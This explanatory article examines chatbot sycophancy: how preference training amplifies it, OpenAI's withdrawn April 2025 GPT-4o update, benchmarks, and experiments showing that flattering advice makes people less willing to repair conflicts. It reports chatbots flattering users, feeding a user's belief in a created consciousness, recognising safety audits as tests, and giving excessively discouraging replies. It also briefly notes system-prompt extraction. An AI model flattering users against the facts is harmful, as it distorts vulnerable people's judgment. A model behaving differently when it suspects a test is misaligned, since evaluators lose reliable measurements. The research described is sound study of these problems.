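# How chatbots can harm mental health, close relationships and trust between people

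## What chatbots are used for and how they could harm

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made chatbots familiar, and by February 2026 about half of American adults used one. Most users want information or help with work. A smaller number talk to a chatbot about their quarrels, worries and loneliness, or have it write to other people for them. Psychologists, psychiatrists, courts and lawmakers now ask whether these uses damage mental health, close relationships and people's trust in one another.

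Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Developers then adjust the model further, in part towards the answers that human raters prefer. The model generates a reply by predicting a word, adding it to the conversation so far, and predicting again. The replies sound human because humans wrote the training text. They also depend on what the user has typed, so a chatbot asked about a quarrel usually has only one side's account of it.

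General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are chatbots marketed for general use. Companion chatbots act as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika users name a single character and talk to it over months. Character.AI users chat with characters that they or other users have designed.

People confided in much cruder programs than today's chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning statements into questions. If a user typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. ELIZA understood nothing, and Weizenbaum said so openly. Yet his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it, and he spent much of his later career warning against such attachments. Replika, which Eugenia Kuyda's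 company Luka launched in 2017, grew out of a chatbot she had made from a dead friend's text messages. Unlike ELIZA, it remembered its users and was a commercial product. The company reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026).

### How common the personal uses are

Published figures for personal use of chatbots range from a fraction of 1% to 72%, mostly because they count different things. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center whether they ever use a chatbot for support or company, so someone who does it once a year counts the same as someone who does it every night. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also asked its 2,028 respondents how often they did so. In *The Rise of AI Companions*,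 Rainie and Husser (2026) screened 4,031 American internet users for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center and classed people as "companion users" if they had used a chatbot for at least one of seven personal purposes in the past six months.

Two recent surveys of minors are *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026). Surveys rely on what people recall, while companies can count conversations or messages in their logs. AINews reported Anthropic's figures for Claude, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT.

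| Source | Population | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults, February 2026 | People who ever use a chatbot this way | Emotional support or advice 10%; companionship 4% |
| Rainie and Husser | US adults online, May 2026 | People with any of seven personal uses in six months | 27% |
| AI Security Institute | UK participants, 2025 | People using AI for emotional purposes | Past year 33%; weekly 8%; daily 4% |
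| McClain and colleagues | US teens aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | People who have ever done so | Emotional support or advice 12%; casual conversation 16% |
| Common Sense Media | US users of AI aged 9 to 17, March 2026 | People who discuss feelings or personal problems with it | Ever 37%; at least weekly 13% |
| AINews | Claude, 2025 | Conversations | Emotional or personal 2.9%; companionship and romantic roleplay under 0.5% |
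| Bengio and colleagues | ChatGPT | Weekly users, then messages, with signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% of users; 0.03% of messages |

The 27% is much higher than the Pew figures because it covers seven uses, including entertainment, which 66% of the group named. Only 20% of the group, or about 5% of online adults, had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which is close to the 4% that Gottfried and colleagues found for companionship. Age makes more difference than the choice of survey. One in five adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center (2026).

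The figures for teenagers need the same care. Common Sense Media's 37% comes from children who already use some form of AI, and more than a third of those who had discussed their feelings did so less than once a month. A year earlier, the same organisation found that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion at least once, a widely repeated figure (Spark & Stitch Institute, *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*). In that survey, 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support (California School Boards Association (CSBA), *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*). McClain and colleagues also got 12% with a different question, and this figure is a better guide than the 72% to how many teenagers rely on chatbots for support.

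Percentages from chat logs are the smallest, because people who confide in a chatbot also use it for other tasks, such as help with spreadsheets. Even these small percentages can represent many people. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. If ChatGPT alone has about that many, 0.15% of them is roughly a million people.

Asking people for their main motive can also understate how many use chatbots for companionship. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by Stanford researchers. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but slightly over half described their chatbot in words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". More than 80% of the chat sessions that 244 of them donated focused on emotional and social support.

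Most personal use, however, takes place on general assistants. In Rainie and Husser's Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, while 1% named Character.AI as the chatbot they used most. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* reports that 5% of people in the British survey had used a chatbot built to be a friend or romantic partner. A rule or study limited to companion apps would therefore miss most of the people concerned.

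### Three ways to do harm

The first mechanism is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or good advice warrant. Someone who describes a fight with their sister but leaves out the worst thing they said may be told that their anger is understandable, and come away surer of being right and less inclined to apologise. If someone instead discusses a false suspicion over hundreds of messages, the same tendency could feed a delusion. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 35% of companion users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, 12% of which concerned relationships. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality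 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic was assessing its own product, which if anything makes the 25% stronger evidence of a problem.

A chatbot used for company answers at any hour, does not tire of a subject and never needs comforting in return. It can do harm if it takes time or confidences that would otherwise have gone to friends or a partner, which researchers call displacement. Some users also develop emotional dependence, needing the chatbot so much that its absence distresses them. Neither is inevitable. Someone with nobody to talk to has no relationships to displace, and a shy person may practise a conversation with a chatbot and then have it with another person. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 72% of chatbot users said chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships with other people, while 13% said they help and 15% said they hurt. But people are poor judges of slow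 changes in their own social lives, so these answers are weak evidence of how chatbots affect relationships.

Machine-written text can weaken trust between people, even those who have never used a chatbot. Readers infer a writer's sincerity and identity from authenticity cues, such as evident effort or a personal style. A two-page condolence letter used to be evidence that its author had spent an evening thinking about the person who died. Now that a chatbot can produce one in seconds, the letter is much weaker evidence. Honest writers lose too, because a reader who can't tell the two kinds of letter apart has reason to discount both. This harm requires only that the text pass for a person's own, so it can occur without flattery or attachment.

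All three can affect the same person. One respondent to the Elon survey often argues with a boyfriend about how often they should be intimate, never tells friends about it, and writes to ChatGPT instead: "The AI validates my feelings with reasoning." The chatbot provides agreement and also replaces a conversation the respondent might have had with a friend. If the respondent also asked it to write a conciliatory message to the boyfriend, he would be reading machine-written text as a sign of his partner's feelings.

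Some combinations are far more extreme. In one of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected, a user repeatedly engaged in sexual roleplay with a chatbot, asked it for a text that would preserve its personality, and pasted that text into one conversation after another. The chatbot then told the user that they had built a form of consciousness. The user's attachment kept the conversation going, while the chatbot's agreement inflated the user's beliefs about the chatbot.

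### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A randomised trial is the most direct test of whether chatbots cause harm. Researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, or to use one of two versions, so that the groups differ on average only in what they received. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is an effect of the chatbot. But most trials last only days or weeks, and they miss rare events. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a trial that gives a chatbot to 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of including no cases.

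Surveys are cheaper and can follow ordinary use, but a single survey shows only correlation. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. AI may have made some of them lonely, or lonely children may look for something to talk to. Common Sense Media says it cannot tell which from its data. The Stanford study of Character.AI users is also correlational, although the word "worsen" in the headline implies causation. A longitudinal survey questions the same people several times, which shows whether heavier use came before or after the loneliness. It still cannot rule out a third factor, such as a divorce, that causes both.

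Evidence on the worst outcomes consists mostly of cases. A case report describes one patient in detail and can establish what happened and in what order, but not how often it happens or whether the patient would have fallen ill anyway. In a clinical record review, researchers search thousands of patients' notes for mentions of chatbots. This yields more cases and a less selective sample, but finds only what clinicians thought worth recording. Chat logs show the conversations themselves. Moore and colleagues had 391,562 messages, but these came from 19 people whose logs reached the researchers because someone reported harm, so they can't be used to estimate rates among users in general.

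Finally, simulations involve no human users. Researchers script the messages, have a second language model play a troubled person, or model the exchange mathematically. They can run thousands of conversations that would be unethical to try on patients. They learn how a chatbot responds or whether a mechanism could work in principle, but they can only guess how a person would react to the replies.

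Trials and surveys also need a measure of the outcome. The UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, has 20 questions, such as how often one feels a lack of companionship, each with answers from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Totals run from 20 to 80. Other studies use shorter scales, so to compare results researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread. This standardised effect size often goes by the name Cohen's *d*:

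*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Suppose that after a month a control group averages 44 points on the loneliness scale and a chatbot group 42, with a standard deviation of 10. Then *d* = (44 − 42) / 10 = 0.2, which is small by convention. A person's score changes by two points if two of their twenty answers move one step. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the control group are lonelier than the average chatbot user, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Effect size is separate from statistical significance, which concerns whether chance could easily have produced the difference. With enough participants, even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

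### The international assessment

Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In February 2026 the report described the evidence on companion chatbots as early and mixed. Some studies linked heavy use to more loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with people. Others found that chatbots relieve loneliness, or found no measurable effect on dependence or social health. The outcome appeared to vary with the user, the chatbot's design and the pattern of use. On mental health more broadly, the report found "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue", and noted that systematic studies were lacking.

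That verdict still leaves reason for concern. Bengio and colleagues also cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania, and research suggesting that chatbots might amplify delusional thinking in people already prone to it. Vulnerable people also seem to use AI more heavily, which would make heavy users look unwell in a survey even if chatbots had no effect on them. An average over all users could also hide harm to the few most at risk.

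## Why chatbots learn to agree with their users

Chatbots agree too much largely because developers train them to give the answers that people prefer. The best-known form of this preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People like good answers, but they also tend to like answers that take their side.

### How preference training works

A rater reads a user's message and two possible answers, A and B, and picks the better one. Say a user writes that she has left her job to sell candles online, and asks what the chatbot thinks. Answer A praises her courage. Answer B asks how many months of savings she has. No company can collect enough of these choices to cover everything users will ask, so developers fit a second neural network, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a number, *r*, and treats the raters' choices as following this rule:

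P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

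The reward is a single number, so it can't show whether raters chose an answer because it was good or because it was pleasant. As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose that raters give quality a weight of 1 and agreement with the user a weight of 0.6. The praise for the candle business is 0.5 worse in quality than the question about savings, but 1 higher in agreement. The difference in reward is

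(1 × −0.5) + (0.6 × 1) = 0.1

and since σ(0.1) is about 0.525, the praise wins about 52.5% of comparisons.

A chatbot that copied the raters would praise slightly more often than it questioned. Optimisation widens this gap because it moves the chatbot towards whichever answer scores higher, however small the lead. In the simplest version, the model writes *N* drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If each draft is equally likely to be the praise or the question, the developer keeps the praise unless every draft is the question. The probability of keeping the praise is therefore 1 − (1/2)^*N*, which is 75% with two drafts, 94% with four and 99.9% with ten. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses *N* as a measure of how hard the developer optimises.

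In practice, developers usually train the model to maximise reward minus a penalty for differing from the model they started with. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the odds in favour of praise become e^(0.1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The chatbot then gives the praise 73% of the time when β is 0.1, and more than 99% of the time when β is 0.02.

Raters' random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias that most raters share does not. Agreement is also easy for a model to add to an answer on any subject, whereas improving an answer about the candle trade, for example, requires knowing something about candles.

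### Do raters really favour agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that raters favour answers that agree with the user. The researchers took pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of an Anthropic dataset, described each pair by 23 features, and fitted a logistic regression to see which features predicted the rater's choice. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. As in the candle example, they wanted both agreement and truth, which becomes a problem when the two conflict.

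In later work, the bias looks smaller and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalyzed the Anthropic data along with two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This correction is important because a rater who prefers agreement when the user is right isn't rewarding sycophancy.

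How much preference training is to blame for chatbots agreeing with their users depends on the reward model. If the reward model can distinguish sound claims from unsound ones, the chatbot may learn to agree only when it should. If it can't, the chatbot learns to agree in general, because even a slightly higher average reward for agreement is enough for optimisation to reinforce it.

Preference training may not be the only cause. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which users' simple statements of opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X", led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Other research it cites traces the behaviour to the late layers of the network, where the user's view overrides facts the model has learnt. This suggests that agreement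 could arise as the model generates its reply, but preference training may still be the cause because it could have changed those layers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

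The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the candle example, this amounts to raising the weight on agreement.

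A thumbs-up comes from the person the answer flatters, usually before that person can see how the advice turns out. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Several checks before the launch failed to stop it. The model did well in automated tests, but none of those that OpenAI used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. This test could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether users were pleased, and a sycophantic model pleases them. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the positive test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

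By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The system prompt may have contributed to the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the withdrawal and found wording that could have encouraged the flattery.

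OpenAI's explanation is credible, partly because it embarrasses the company. But the post-mortem describes no experiment in which engineers removed only the thumbs-up signal, so how much that signal contributed remains a guess. The episode also shows the limits of written rules, since OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that it had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

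OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a launch over personality problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let users opt in to testing models early. It wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

### Warmth and agreement

A developer can also make a chatbot sycophantic without rewarding agreement. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute retrained five language models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. They defined warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions.

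The warm versions made more factual mistakes. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), found that their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and that reliability suffered most when users expressed vulnerability. The warm versions were also 40% more likely to validate a user's false belief, according to Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026). This is a relative increase, so if an original model went along with 30 false beliefs in 100, its warm version would go along with about 42. Most models will confirm that coughing does not stop a heart attack, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response" and treated the idea as plausible.

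The experiment shows that training for warmth can cause these errors, though companies have other ways of making a model friendly and can train for accuracy at the same time. The finding about vulnerable users is the most worrying for mental health, because someone who is upset is more likely to want warmth from a chatbot and can be harmed more by a mistake it states confidently.

### Measuring social sycophancy

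Many questions about quarrels and life choices have no right answer to check a chatbot's reply against, so researchers need another way to tell when it affirms too much. The best-known attempt is a benchmark introduced in *ELEPHANT* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues. It borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. A chatbot can protect a user's face by affirming misguided actions or by holding back a correction that the user needs. *ELEPHANT* compared eight models with human advisers on two sets of questions. The models protected face in both ways far more often than the humans did, and they offered emotional validation in 76% of cases.

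Validation can be helpful, as when a chatbot tells a bereaved person that their grief makes sense, so the 76% figure is not a rate of sycophancy. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, lists the benchmark's current dimensions as validation, indirectness, framing and moral. The first three scorers check, respectively, whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings, hedges, and accepts the user's account of the problem. Good advice can do any of these things.

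*FIGS* (2026) tested this objection with deliberately cold replies that kept all three scores as low as possible. The replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate check of whether they gave the user as much validation as the situation called for. ELEPHANT's moral test is harder to game because it includes both perspectives on a conflict. A model that sides with the husband when he asks and with the wife when she asks is following the user, regardless of who is right. Scoring single replies also misses a common pattern in longer conversations, where a chatbot starts with a sound judgment and softens it each time the user pushes back.

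### Has sycophancy fallen?

On companies' own tests, it has. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a benchmark site, lists OpenAI's scores for its GPT-5 models, and a fact-checking note, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), records Anthropic's scores for Claude 4.5. More recent results come from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. They include Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

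| Source | Models compared | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, via Wizwand | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sycophancy on a fixed set of prompts | 14.5 down to 5.2, or 4 for the version that reasons before answering |
| Anthropic, via *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* | Claude Opus 4.1 and the Claude 4.5 models | Sycophancy in simulated conversations | 70 to 85% lower |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | Sycophancy in an automated audit | "Markedly improved" |
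| Anthropic, September 2026 | Earlier Claude models and Mythos 5.1 | Sycophancy in an automated audit | Lower overall |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Emotional reliance in simulated conversations | Improved |

The last row concerns a related problem. The GPT-6 Astra card has no heading for sycophancy in its chapters on model safety, health and alignment, but it does report safer replies to simulated users who show signs of dependence, mental illness or self-harm. In an independent evaluation, the research group Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of chatbots released up to July 2026. It also found that newer models responded much better to obvious crises, though some still had trouble with stories and roleplay about suicide. A chatbot that handles a crisis well can still tell someone they were right to walk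 out on their sister, so these results are only weak evidence about everyday flattery.

GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 came out after these tests. Readers can't use the table to rank the companies, because each company used its own test.

In Anthropic's audit, one Claude model plays the user in about 4,100 sessions, and another scores the replies on several dozen dimensions. The scoring model counts any "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition" as sycophancy. Anthropic says that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, that most sessions are in English, and that the audit has limited coverage of very long conversations, where a delusional spiral would develop.

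Tests of this kind are also in doubt because models increasingly recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it took the situation for a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Nobody has shown that this lowers the sycophancy scores, but it could. Anthropic's study of personal guidance used real conversations, so it is closer to what users experience. Repeating that study with the newest models would be more useful than another simulated audit.

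The improvement has had a downside. Anthropic also scores "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. These replies became slightly more common in Sonnet 5 as its sycophancy fell, and Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on both this measure and warmth.

The candle example suggests why the balance is hard to strike. One possible fix is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction along these lines. With a penalty of 0.6 per unit of agreement, the praise goes from leading by 0.1 to trailing by 0.5, and the question about savings wins 62% of comparisons. But if the user has two years' savings and a full order book, "Go ahead" is the right answer, and it loses the same 0.6. A good correction has to penalise only the agreement that the facts don't support, and chatbots giving personal advice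 often lack those facts.

### The incentive to please

Users like chatbots that agree with them, so companies have a commercial reason to leave some sycophancy in place. In an experiment that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*, participants preferred flattering chatbots even when the chatbots gave them bad advice, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users grieved for it.

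A chatbot can learn to flatter its users even if its developer isn't trying to maximise the time they spend on it. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it does not judge ChatGPT's success by time spent, which may well be true. But its account of the GPT-4o update mentions no target for time spent, and feedback from a thumbs-up button was enough to push the model towards flattery. OpenAI also said that its A/B tests look at usage patterns as well as ratings, so how much people use a model can influence whether it launches, even if nobody trains the model to increase usage.

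Companies also have reasons to resist sycophancy. A business that pays for help with its accounts wants to hear about mistakes, and the GPT-4o update embarrassed OpenAI enough that the company began reversing it within days. The incentive to make chatbots sycophantic seems real but not overwhelming, since companies publish sycophancy scores and accept models that come across as less warm.

Developers are still under pressure to make chatbots that please users, however. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him alongside complaints that the model misunderstands what users want and optimises for what an AI grader would score highly. Making it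 nicer could simply mean making it better at understanding requests. If it also means making it warmer, the Oxford experiment is a good reason to check whether the model still corrects people when they are wrong.

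## What flattering advice does to people's judgment and conflicts

People who tell a chatbot about a quarrel often want to know whether they were in the wrong and what to do next. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a flattering answer changes what they conclude. The researchers first measured how often chatbots side with the user. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, after preregistering their hypotheses and analyses (putting them on record in advance).

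### How often chatbots take the user's side

The team gave three sets of prompts to 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The first set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, along with answers from Reddit users or professional columnists. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was to blame. The strangers had blamed the poster in all 2,000. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

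The researchers scored the answers by their action endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = explicit approvals / (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals)

The rate counts only replies that openly approve or disapprove of the user's action. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the counts for each model in their preprint of the same title. In its replies to the advice questions, GPT-4o approved 577 times and disapproved 55 times, so its rate was 577/632, or 91%.

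The headline result, that the models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did, is a difference in percentage points. On the advice questions, the models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate of 39% and more than double it. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero because the researchers had picked posts where the verdict went against the poster, so a relative increase can't be calculated. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the 49% covers these two sets together. Scientific American described the models as "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user, which understates the gap.

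Counting only explicit verdicts also affects the result, because it excludes 57% to 86% of the models' replies to the advice questions and 68% of the human ones. When every reply is counted, the preprint's figures imply that about 25% of the models' replies openly approved and about 3% openly disapproved, compared with about 12% and 19% of the human replies. The large gap between models and humans therefore comes more from how rarely the models disapprove than from how often they approve.

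On the Reddit posts, where the models could give only a verdict, they judged the poster not at fault in 51% of cases. Random verdicts would have done so about half the time, so this number alone can't show whether the models were flattering the poster or judging poorly. The advice questions are better evidence that the models tend to side with the user. On the harmful statements, the models' average rate was 47%, ranging from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek, but there was no human comparison. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models that are now old.

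### Three experiments on quarrels

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. In one, a man spends Christmas at his brother's house and tells his parents and siblings that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Some participants read a reply that took their side, and others read one that told them they were wrong. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making things better or changing something about themselves.

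For the third experiment, the researchers recruited people who remembered a conflict of their own that was very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party or going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. Each participant discussed the conflict with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The flattering version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical version was instructed to treat them as the opposite, though it stayed polite and empathic. When the researchers fed the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, they endorsed users about as often as the flattering version did.

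| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, flattering against critical | Willingness to repair, flattering against critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with replies presented as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

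In the live chat, the 25% is about one point on the seven-point scale and the 10% about half a point. The effects may have been smaller there because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, and have often already made up their minds. The live chat is still the most informative of the three because it is closest to how people use chatbots.

Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating. But the participants were only imagining themselves in the conflict, nobody received the messages, and the participants had been asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong.

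People also preferred the flattering replies. In the live chat, they rated these replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot's competence 8% more and its morals 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Training chatbots on people's preferences can therefore reward flattery.

### Why tone and labels made no difference

The first experiment also tested whether flattery works through charm. Half the participants got replies in the manner of a close friend ("Hey there"), and the other half got the same content in neutral, machine-like prose. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This doesn't contradict the Oxford experiment on warmth, because the training there changed what the models said as well as how they said it.

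The second experiment kept the machine-like replies but told some participants that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Those who thought the writer was an AI trusted it less and rated its advice lower, but the flattery influenced them just as much. Labelling advice as AI-written identifies its source, but readers still don't learn that the advice is one-sided or what the other side is.

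Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattering advice does harm by leaving out the other person's side. In the live chats, the flattering model mentioned the other person less often than the critical model did, and it considered that person's point of view in under 10% of its replies. The flattering reply to the expectant father is a subtler example, because it mentions his sister-in-law's miscarriage but only to praise him for having been considerate about it. The critical reply points out that he could have told his parents privately at another time.

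This explanation is plausible but comes from an exploratory analysis. The flattering model was instructed to see the user as justified, so it is unsurprising that its replies included little in defense of anyone else. A direct test would be to add the other person's perspective to a flattering reply and check whether the effect shrinks.

Flattery can also be hard to recognise. The models seldom told users outright that they were "right". When one user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, a model answered that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Stanford reports that participants rated the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective. In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought their adviser was more objective.

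### The missing neutral chatbot

The most serious weakness of the experiments is that they compare a chatbot that always took the user's side with one that always took the other side. The live-chat figures imply that people rated their own rightness at about 5.2 after the flattering chatbot and 4.2 after the critical one. If they would have said 5.0 without talking to any chatbot, then criticism lowered their rating by about 0.8 and flattery raised it by only about 0.2. The study can't rule this out. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) similarly object in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the design can't show how getting advice from a chatbot compares with not using one.

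The later paper *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an additional experiment in which 1,099 people considered interpersonal conflicts with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the flattering chatbot had not made them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and Cinoo Lee also co-authored this paper, so the result doesn't come from rival researchers. In a three-week trial by the same team, users of a flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but no more certain than users of a neutral one.

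These outcomes are not the same as feeling right or wanting to apologise, so the question remains open. But the simplest reading of the combined results is that a good part of the original effect came from the critical chatbot making people reconsider.

Whether that counts as better judgment depends on the quarrel. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit voters had blamed the protagonist, so criticism was arguably the right answer. But for the live chat, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, and the critical chatbot condemned everyone's conduct regardless of the details. Someone who had good reason to leave a sibling out of a small party may not owe an apology, and isn't morally at fault for being less willing to give one.

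A narrower practical worry remains. Someone who is in the wrong and asks a flattering chatbot instead of a frank friend loses the chance to find out. Honest criticism seems able to make people reconsider, but chatbots rarely offered it.

### Whose judgment is the standard?

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments establish cause and effect, but questioned the human baseline because highly rated comments from strangers may not resemble the advice people get in ordinary life. Meng wrote that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

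Cheng's team answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role a chatbot plays, and that users expect it to be an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider at once. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because people often see AI as neutral and objective. Their results also held when they used the judgments of paid online workers. They wrote that it is an open question whether friends and relatives would agree with the user more or less than strangers do.

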